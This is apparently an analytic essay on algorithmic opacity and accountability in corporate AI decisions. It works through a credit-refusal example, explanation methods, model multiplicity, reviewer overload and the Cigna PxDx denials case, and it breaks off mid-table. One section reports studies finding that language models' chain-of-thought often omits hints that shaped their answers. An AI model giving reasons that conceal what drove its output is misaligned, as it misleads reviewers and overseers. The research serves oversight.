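# Algorithmic Opacity in Corporate AI Decisions: Accountability, Human Oversight and the Comparison with Government

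## Accountability, opacity and the path of an AI-assisted decision through a company

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants reach an interview, which insurance claims to pay and what price to quote a customer. Algorithmic opacity is the difficulty of finding out how such a system arrived at its output, or why the company acted on it. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers care about it mainly because of accountability. If nobody at a bank can say why it refused a loan, it is hard to see who could defend the refusal, or correct it if it was a mistake. Government agencies use similar systems to decide on benefits, taxes and even the use of force, and it is an open question whether opacity causes the same problems there.

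How far opacity weakens accountability depends on what the two words mean, and writers use both of them loosely.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given official was accountable. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which may call the actor to account. The forum could be a court, a superior, an auditor or a journalist, for example. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

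Scholars dispute that last clause, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it because an actor who risks nothing is only handing over information. He counts bad publicity as well as formal penalties, and an ombudsman who cannot impose fines may still win redress for a complainant. The definition also implies that transparency alone is not accountability. A bank could publish everything about its lending model and still not have accounted to anyone, if no particular forum examined the material and questioned the bank.

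Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, and his forums include parliaments and voters. His definition also applies to companies, because it does not depend on public office. A company has no electorate, but it answers to courts, regulators, auditors and a board. How much it must explain, and to whom, varies.

Four tests for any particular decision come out of this:

1. Can anyone find out what happened?
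2. Can anyone explain why?
3. Could anyone have changed it?
4. Does anyone have to answer for it?

The tests about finding out and explaining spell out the actor's duty to inform and justify. They are worth keeping separate, as Johan Olsen does in a 2015 formulation quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*. His formulation puts establishing the facts before assigning causes and applying standards. The test about answering covers judgment and consequences. The test about changing the decision has less direct support, because Bovens treats control as broader than accountability. But he says that actors must justify *their conduct*, and a clerk who had no power to withhold her approval is a witness with very little conduct to justify. Without this test, one risks blaming the wrong person.

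A decision can pass some of the tests and fail others. For example, a company may keep complete and accurate logs that nobody can interpret, or pay compensation for a refusal that nobody can explain.

### Opaque to whom?

In *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave in 2009. Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its relevant elements. Taken literally, this makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone. For decisions about people, a narrower sense is more useful, in which a decision is opaque to someone with a stake in it if they *cannot find out* how or why the company reached it. As in Humphreys's definition, opacity is always relative to a person.

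In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company knows how its system works but chooses not to disclose it. The second is lack of expertise, where the information is available but the person who needs it cannot read code or statistics. The third is technical inscrutability, where a model that learned from data may combine its inputs in ways that do not correspond to any reasoning a person could follow, so even its builders struggle to understand it. The remedy depends on the source. A court order can force a company to disclose how its system works, and a hired expert can explain the code or statistics, but neither helps much when the model's own engineers cannot interpret it.

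Müller classifies opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. He gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons if it wished. He calls this shallow opacity and observes that it results from a choice by the party with the power. In standard or black-box opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either, and in deep opacity they could not discover them with any amount of effort. A customer who is refused cannot tell which kind she faces, because she does not know whether the bank is unwilling or unable to explain.

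Müller wants the people who use a machine to be able to justify what they did on the strength of its output, a demand we already make of loan officers. He cites Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who argue that critics hold machines to a double standard, and he concedes that human abilities to explain decisions are "not too impressive". The objection has some merit, since a loan officer who says she refused an application because of irregular income may be making up a reason after the event. But it assumes a stronger demand than Müller's, because he does not want the machine to give its reasons.

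### One credit application

Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a £5,000 loan. Lenders differ in the details, but the sequence is ordinary.

The decision begins well before she applies, at the company that built the scoring model. This vendor trained the model on past borrowers' repayment records. People whom lenders turned away have no such records, so the data don't show whether applicants like them would repay. The vendor's engineers know which records they dropped and where the model performed badly, but the bank may learn little of this. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise UK financial firms, asked about such purchases in their latest joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to the summary in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that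 firms reported and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. For the highly material systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, which a bank can have without knowing how the model was built or where it performs badly.

The model turns the woman's application into one number, a 7.1% probability that she will default. At this point, the system keeps no record of which facts raised the number or how confident one should be in it, unless someone built it to do so.

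To turn a predicted probability of default into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, which it sets by comparing what it could earn with what it could lose. Suppose it earns *m* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that she does not. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when (1 − *p*)*m* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *m*/(*m* + *L*). With a margin of £300 and a loss of £4,700, the cut-off is 300/5,000, or 6%, so the bank rejects the applicant, whose predicted probability of default is 7.1%. If the bank had priced the loan to earn £400, the cut-off would have been about 7.8% and she would have been approved. Explaining the refusal therefore means explaining both the prediction and the cut-off. The vendor can explain only the prediction, since the cut-off was set by a credit committee that knows nothing about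 her.

The application now reaches a reviewer, the employee who checks the model's output before it takes effect. He sees the score, a recommendation to decline and perhaps a line or two of reasons, but not the training data or the arithmetic behind the cut-off. He may know something that the model's inputs leave out, such as that the applicant called to explain a gap in her earnings. Unless he writes this down, it will be missing from the record too.

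His manager sees totals, such as applications handled, the approval rate and how often reviewers depart from the recommendation. A reviewer who doubts the model needs a way to report that doubt to senior staff, but may not have one. In its examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA criticised some firms for deploying tools before they set up governance, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating them or for challenging decisions. The directors are even further from individual decisions. A quarterly report may give them loss rates and complaint numbers for the whole loan book, and those averages can look healthy even if the model treats some group of applicants badly.

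The applicant learns that she did not meet the lending criteria. She knows her circumstances better than anyone else on the path, but she knows the least about which of them affected the decision. The FCA accepts that a firm cannot always explain a complex system in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it wants customers to understand that the firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This information would tell the applicant how to complain, but not necessarily what to complain about.

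The regulator has the strongest right to ask questions but relies most on what other people wrote down, and the National Law Review's account of the FCA's findings also mentions gaps in auditability and documentation. Trade secrecy can make these problems worse, but most of the information lost along the path is lost because each person passes on only what the next one seems to need, not because anyone conceals it.

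The refusal passes the first of the four tests, that someone can find out what happened, if the bank kept the inputs, the score, the model version and the threshold in force that day. Explaining the refusal requires both the vendor and the credit committee. The committee could have changed the outcome by moving the threshold, and the reviewer could have changed it if the bank lets him overrule the score and gives him time to examine the case. The FCA's position is that the firm is accountable for the decision, whatever it bought and from whom. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also expects the firm to be able to say who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

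Opinion in the industry is less settled. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed firms, vendors and regulators around the world on accountability. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm (38%), but only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

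### Where the human stands

In the example, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. A bank could instead have a human on the loop, where the system issues refusals by itself while an employee monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong, such as refusals doubling overnight. The bank could also leave individual cases entirely to the system.

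These arrangements mainly affect whether anyone could have changed the outcome. An employee who monitors a stream of decisions could have changed this refusal only if something drew her attention to it in time, and one wrongful refusal among thousands of sound ones draws no attention. A reviewer who approves each case seems better placed, but only if he examines it. In nominal review, the file records an approval that rests on no real examination, so the decision is effectively made without a human in the loop. Yet it is never quite accurate to say that no human was involved, because somebody chose the threshold and somebody decided to let the system run.

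Opacity also depends on the kind of system. A predictive score such as the 7.1% is a narrow output, and a bank can at least compare it with what borrowers later do. A language model might read the whole file and write a paragraph recommending refusal because the applicant's income is irregular. That paragraph reads like a reason, but it may not report what actually produced the recommendation, and a reviewer may easily forget to ask whether it does. An agent can also act. It could request bank statements, update the file and send the letter, and finding out what happened would then mean reconstructing a series of steps, each of which shaped the next.

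These distinctions are independent of one another. For example, a bank can apply a simple score without anyone reviewing it, yet require approval for every step an AI agent takes.

### How many companies do this

The best recent figures come from finance, and they measure different things. The Bank of England and the FCA survey UK firms, while the Cambridge survey covered 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions worldwide, as well as vendors and regulators.

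| Source of the figure | Who answered | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK firms | Firms already using AI | 75% |
| Legal 500, on the 2026 UK survey | 196 UK firms | Firms using AI | 86% |
| Legal 500, on the 2026 UK survey | 105 firms that completed the full survey | Firms that have deployed agents | 80% |
| Legal 500, on the 2026 UK survey | The same 105 firms | Firms with agents that have broad autonomy | 2% |
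| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | Firms adopting AI at some level | 81% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | The same 352 firms | Firms adopting agents, pilots included | 52% |

The rise from 75% to 86% should be read with caution because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between the two surveys. Finance is also not typical of the wider economy. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes the earlier figure of around 75% as significantly higher than the average across the economy.

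These numbers count firms rather than decisions about people, so a firm with one internal chatbot counts the same as a firm that scores every applicant. The Cambridge researchers found that four of the five most common uses were back-office work, led by process automation (79%), though 54% of firms also reported AI in credit risk modelling. Agents seem to be further from the customer. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that most deployed agents make recommendations, while people decide and execute. Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. For now, a refusal like the one above is therefore more likely to involve a score and an employee than an agent acting alone. The figures don't show how much the employee does, because "a human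 decides" is the firm's own description and could mean either careful examination or nominal review.

### Many hands before AI

Large organisations divided responsibility among many people long before they had AI, so AI-assisted decisions should be compared with that practice rather than with a bank in which one clerk knew the reasons for every refusal. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which many people handle a decision, committees inherit rules that no current member wrote, and the people who wrote them have often left before anyone notices that the rules work badly. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, made a related point about AI agents in a November 2026 speech. According to Legal 500, he said that delegation is not new, and neither is the risk that the party given a task will pursue something other than what the party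 assigning it wanted.

Bovens lists four ways forums have dealt with this problem. They can hold the organisation itself liable. They can start at the top and assign blame down the chain of command. They can hold any member answerable for the organisation's conduct, which is quick but usually unjust. Or they can judge each individual by their actual contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach.

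AI adds to a problem that companies already had. Reliance on outside suppliers and the volume of decisions look like differences of degree, though perhaps large ones. A step in the decision that no person took and no person can fully reconstruct looks more like a difference in kind. A committee's reasons may be lost, but a court can at least question its surviving members. This difference affects the four strategies unequally. A court can order the bank to compensate the applicant without knowing which employee did what or what went on inside the model. To judge individuals by their contributions, it has to know who contributed what, and that information tends to get lost as the decision passes through the company.

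## Why the reasons behind a model's output are hard to recover

Suppose the bank in the credit example kept every record, including the woman's application, the model version, the 7.1% score and the 6% cut-off, and the vendor's engineers are willing to help. The bank could still struggle to explain why the score was 7.1% and not, say, 5%. How hard this is depends heavily on the type of model.

### Scorecards and trained models

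The older way to score applicants is with a scorecard, a table that lists the points given for each fact about them. Here is an invented one with a pass mark of 180.

| Fact | Her record | Her points | Most points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 40 | 90 |
| Share of card limit in use | 53% | 50 | 80 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 years | 45 | 70 |
| Total | | 135 | 240 |

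She falls 45 points short. Compared with the best possible record, she loses 50 points for the missed payment, 30 for the card balance and 25 for the short history. The missed payment is the largest reason, and without it she would have scored 185 and passed. Anyone with the table can check this on paper, using the same calculation that produced the decision rather than an explanation constructed afterwards.

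Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, explain how scorecard points are calculated. For each category, a statistician measures how common it is among borrowers who defaulted relative to those who repaid, then multiplies the result by a weight from a regression. The measure ignores the rest of the applicant's file, which makes a scorecard easy to read but rather crude. Using 85% of a card limit gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with several.

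Gradient-boosted trees, a common kind of trained model, don't have this restriction. Training builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their outputs. One tree may count a high card balance against an applicant only if her accounts are new, and another only if she recently applied for credit elsewhere. The bank can print the complete rule, tree by tree, but no single line would show how card balances affect the score, because their effect is spread across many branches and changes with the rest of the record. A neural network is even harder to read because it consists of numerical weights, most of which don't stand for anything in particular. Nobody can look up the reason for a score because the training procedure only adjusted numbers until the predictions fitted past repayments, and nobody ever formulated a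 reason.

### Dividing up a score

Companies therefore run a second calculation to explain the model's output. One kind, feature attribution, assigns each fact about the applicant a share of the score. A widely used version, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how a lender can use Shapley's formula to choose the reasons it gives in a refusal notice. The inputs are the model, the applicant's record and a reference profile of an approved applicant.

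Suppose for simplicity that the model uses only two facts, missed payments and card balance. A reference customer with a clean record and a low balance has a predicted default risk of 3%. Giving him the woman's missed payment raises it to 5%, giving him only her high balance raises it to 4%, and giving him both raises it to her 7.1%. If the missed payment goes in first, it adds 2 percentage points and the balance then adds 2.1. If the balance goes in first, it adds 1 and the missed payment adds 3.1. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payment contributes 2.55 points and the balance 1.55, which together make up the 4.1 points between her and the reference customer. The notice would name the missed payment first. (The published procedure uses log-odds instead of percentages, but the averaging is the same.)

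With *d* facts, the contribution of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the facts in *S* come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* go in before *i*.

The formula is exact, but its answer depends on the comparison used. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had serious recent arrears and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, her arrears were the largest reason for the refusal. With the same model and the same applicant, her card use became the largest reason when she was compared with people who had passed with arrears more like hers and who used 27% of their credit on average. US credit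 rules mention more than one comparison group that a lender may use, so either answer could appear in a proper notice. Scorecards also depend on the comparison, since the 50 points above came from comparing the applicant with the best possible record.

SHAP software often fills in the missing facts from a random sample of past records instead of a single reference customer, so the answer can change from one run to the next. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held the model and the applicant fixed and ran the calculation five times with different samples of 100 records. On a large credit dataset, with a neural network as the model, two runs had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. A lender can avoid this variation by using one fixed reference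 customer. With ten groups of facts, there are then only 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so the lender does not need to sample. But a consistent answer may still be questionable. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background records into clusters, the runs agreed much more with one another, though their top features often differed from those computed on the full data.

SHAP is also only one of several methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and often found disagreement. When they asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts,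 86% of the responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is only apparent, because the methods compute different quantities and should be expected to disagree. On this view, a method is unstable only if it gives conflicting results on identical settings. This seems mathematically right, but it doesn't help the applicant much, because somebody at the bank or the vendor still has to choose which quantity counts as "the reason", and the choice won't appear in her notice.

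### Looking for the change that would have mattered

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's record that would have reversed the decision. A program searches for the smallest change that would get her approved. It uses the model, the approval cut-off, her record, a list of the facts that may vary and a measure of how big a change is.

In the two-fact model, clearing the card balance would have lowered her risk to 5%, and not having missed the payment would have lowered it to 4%. Either would have put her below the 6% cut-off, so both explanations are true and the bank has to choose between them. Attribution ranks the missed payment first, but the balance is what she can change. Counterfactuals, unlike attribution, also depend on the cut-off. If the bank had set it at 4.5%, clearing the balance would not have been enough, although her score and its attribution would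 be the same.

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant which changes would have reversed the decision, but the search for one can turn up changes that nobody could make. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and share of limit in use as a single block, because changing one alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. A counterfactual also applies only to the version of the model used to generate it. If an applicant pays off her card but the bank retrains the model before she reapplies, the advice may no longer hold.

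### Other models would have decided differently

Even a perfect explanation of the bank's model would not explain why the bank was using that model. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, and these models can produce different results for the same person.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose to measure this for each person with a conflict ratio, the share of comparable models that are in the minority on that person's case. If 120 of 200 models would approve someone and 80 would refuse, the ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. On a dataset of US criminal defendants, 500 small decision trees were not unanimous for about 48% of people. This measure makes the problem look as large as possible, because one dissenting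 tree is enough to count as disagreement. The main experiments also used a loose standard for comparability, including any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the seriousness of the problem depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and that disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests, even where many good models exist.

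For some people, a model's decision can depend on something as trivial as randomness in its training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in batches of 100, varying only sources of randomness such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Networks of nearly equal accuracy disagreed about individual cases, and some that gave the same answer relied on different features. The data were images and standard benchmark tables, so the size of the effect may be different for loans. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports something similar with credit features, where equally accurate models gave different SHAP rankings of credit history, inquiries, delinquencies and utilisation.

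Comparable models probably disagree mostly near the cut-off, and 7.1% is not far from 6%. If half of them would have approved the woman, then "you missed a payment" is true of the bank's model but omits the important fact that her refusal depended on which model the bank happened to use. Her result might have depended just as much on which loan officer she got, but a bank can measure the effect of model choice by training a few dozen alternatives. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that people, not the system alone, decide the cases with high conflict ratios, which a bank can't identify unless it has compared models in this way.

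### When the model writes its own reasons

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning in English, before they answer. This text seems to offer a way to recover the model's reasons, and researchers have tested whether it reports what caused the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. The reasoning mentioned an influential hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7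 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, so the low figures of 2025 are not inevitable. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% across the models for hints that appealed to someone's stated opinion. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. In a bank, such a hint might be a note on the file that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model could follow the note and then write a sensible paragraph about irregular income, and a reviewer who saw only that paragraph would be least able to tell that the note had influenced the decision.

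These percentages depend on how the cases are scored. In earlier work, Young compared three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, based on tests of three fairly small models: reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and a model may name the hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. Its method is to restart the model many times from different points in the reasoning and measure where the hinted answer becomes more likely. If the influence is spread out, the written steps might all be genuine and still omit the deciding influence on the answer.

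Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued, in Young's summary, that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative for monitoring the model even if it does not mirror the internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) likewise treats the step from computation to written reasoning as separate from the step from that reasoning to an outside monitor, each with its own limits. Written reasoning may be good enough for a safety team that reads thousands of passages to find out whether a model is misbehaving. The applicant needs more, because the reason in her file has to be the one that influenced her result.

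The bank can check the stated reason directly by replacing the irregular income in her file with a regular one and running the model again. If the model still recommends refusal, that reason was at least not necessary for the outcome.

### Running an old decision again

That check works only if the bank can still run the model it used. For a scorecard, the bank needs the table and her answers, but for a trained model it needs the exact version, her data as they stood that day and any code that prepared them. Her credit file will have changed since then, and the model may have too. As Apicella and colleagues point out, replacing or retraining a model can lead to inconsistent decisions about the same person over time, so the new version is poor evidence of why the old one refused her.

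If the bank uses a language model, it also has to keep the full instructions it gave the model, any documents the system looked up and the settings that control randomness, since with ordinary settings the same model can produce different text from the same input. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may withdraw or update it. Asking the current model why it refused her in March does not help, because it has no record of that decision unless someone supplies one, and it will write a new explanation that fits the file.

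Müller calls opacity shallow when a bank could discover the reasons for its decision if it wished. But once the model version that made a decision is gone, even a willing bank with good logs may be unable to explain that decision.

### Are people any easier to explain?

The reasons behind human decisions are also hard to recover. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues argue that algorithms are held to a higher standard of transparency than people, citing evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. One explanation for this double standard comes from psychology. As Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones.

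Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the premises of that argument. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weak, because if loan officers explain their decisions badly, perhaps banks should demand better explanations from both the officers and the AI systems. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, goes further and argues that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some kinds of situation.

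Kleinberg and his colleagues make a better case for algorithms, because it does not rest on human failings alone. In a passage that Chicago Booth quotes, they call human cognition "the ultimate 'black box,' even to ourselves". To show that recruiters favoured white-sounding names, researchers had to send out résumés that differed in the name, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. An investigator with access to an algorithm can change the name and rerun it as often as she likes. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) adds that building an algorithm requires far more specificity than human decisions usually allow. Their earlier *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) accepts that algorithms are opaque, even mathematically, but argues that they can make discrimination easier to prove.

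This seems largely right for discrimination, since a single refusal rarely proves bias and a pattern across thousands might. But many complaints are about a single decision. Suppose the missed payment on the woman's file belongs to someone else with the same name. Her refusal would be a mistake even if the model passed every test for accuracy and equal treatment across 10,000 applicants. To correct it, someone has to know that the missed payment contributed to her refusal.

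Kleinberg's side can answer that a single case can also be tested. The bank can delete the payment from the applicant's file and run the model again, whereas nobody can repeat a loan officer's decision with one fact removed. That is an advantage, as long as the bank still has the old model and the records. But the test only shows what changed the model's output, and someone at the bank must still justify giving that factor so much weight. A loan officer's reason may be partly invented, but it commits her to something. If she cites irregular income, the applicant can produce payslips, and she must then withdraw the reason or find another. A bank can commit itself to a reason for a model's refusal in the same way, provided someone there has checked that the reason made a difference, using this applicant's file and the version of the model that refused the loan.

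## How speed and volume exceed human review

Checking whether a stated reason affected a refusal takes time, even if the bank has kept the applicant's file and the model it used. Someone has to read the application, compare it with the model's inputs and judge whether the result makes sense. If recommendations arrive faster than reviewers can do this, some refusals will go out unexamined, however conscientious the reviewers are.

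### Decisions, reviewers and the gap between them

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval (*G*) with the rate at which people can properly verify them (*H*). A company can raise *G* by running more copies of the system in parallel, but *H* grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Their main example is software development, where AI agents write code, automated tests check parts of it and a person approves the result, but they apply the argument to any process that combines high volume with individual approval.

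The argument depends on two definitions. A person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises her formal right to make it, whether or not she understands it. She has *capacity* if, in the time available, she can work out what went into the decision, what the system did with it and how it could have gone wrong, well enough that holding her responsible would be fair. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision *D* when *D* has taken effect and nobody had both:

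Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) and, for every *E*, not [Authority(*E*, *D*) and Capacity(*E*, *D*)]

Human review can become nominal without anyone breaking a rule. The reviewer relies on automated checks, the checks rely on what the AI agent reported about its own work, and every part does what its designers intended. The records don't reveal the problem, because a nominal review leaves the same entry as a careful one.

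Suppose the bank's model issues 1,000 recommendations a day and four reviewers have seven hours each to check them. Together they have 28 hours, or about 101 seconds per case. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 140 cases a day, and *G* is about seven times *H*. The bank would need 29 reviewers to review every case properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Reviewers could miss errors even without this bias, because 101 seconds may not be enough time to reach the other information.

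The four reviewers could share their time equally and give each case 101 seconds, or they could examine 140 cases properly and approve the other 860 unread. Under the second approach, the share of decisions that somebody understood is *H*/*G*, which is 28% at 500 cases a day, 14% at 1,000 and 7% at 2,000.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once *G* exceeds *H* by some factor τ, the time per decision drops below the minimum needed to understand it, and review stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. In the example, if nobody can understand a case in less than six minutes, then τ is 2, and reviewers who divide their time equally among cases can no longer understand any of them once the daily number passes 280. But review doesn't fail all at once if reviewers concentrate on some of the cases. Nor does it if the cases vary in difficulty, because reviewers who have to hurry will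 stop understanding the complicated applications well before the simple ones.

The paper offers no measurements of *G*, *H* or τ at any company, and says the argument doesn't need them because for any fixed *H*, some value of *G* is large enough for review to fail. This is true but not very informative, since any team would fail at a million cases a day and the bank wants to know whether its own team is failing at 1,000. The conclusion also depends heavily on the paper's conditions, which include that every decision needs its own approval and that nobody is accountable for a whole batch. The claim is limited to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. The model therefore gives a company good reason to count its cases and reviewers, but it isn't a substitute for those counts.

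### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system at the health insurer Cigna. A Cigna team listed the tests and procedures it would accept for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims that did not match the list. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

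The documents also show that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which makes that average easier to believe. Even if she had done nothing else for seven hours every working day, she would have had less than nine seconds for each claim. At 12 minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials would have required about 200 doctors working full time.

The reason for a PxDx denial was that the procedure was not on the list for that diagnosis, and anyone with the list could have confirmed it. A company's human review can therefore be nominal even when its system is easy to understand.

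A denial normally went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests than to deny them. That expense limited how many claims the company could afford to deny, and PxDx removed the limit. Cigna added one nerve test to the list after its officials estimated in 2014 that doing so would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The company had been paying all of those claims without review.

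Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind the list, defended the system differently. He agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims, but said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny anyway. If he is right about a particular claim, having a doctor spend 12 minutes on it would have added expense without changing the decision.

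Muney's defence depends on how often the list was wrong, and the system was unlikely to reveal its mistakes. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. A denial is final in practice for anyone who pays the bill and gives up, so Romanchuk and Bondar's argument still applies even though denials are formally reversible.

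Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. All six also lost their claims for wrongful denial of benefits. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*, the court concluded that the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

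According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to run their health plans in the members' interest, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let these claims proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The remaining case is therefore about whether Cigna carried out the review it had promised, and the plaintiffs do not have to prove that any particular denial was medically wrong.

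Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. According to Hoff (2026) in the legal news service Law360, they argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case.

### A company that doubled its output

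Cigna built PxDx to avoid individual review, so the case doesn't show what happens to reviewers as their load grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges them into the product.

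| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

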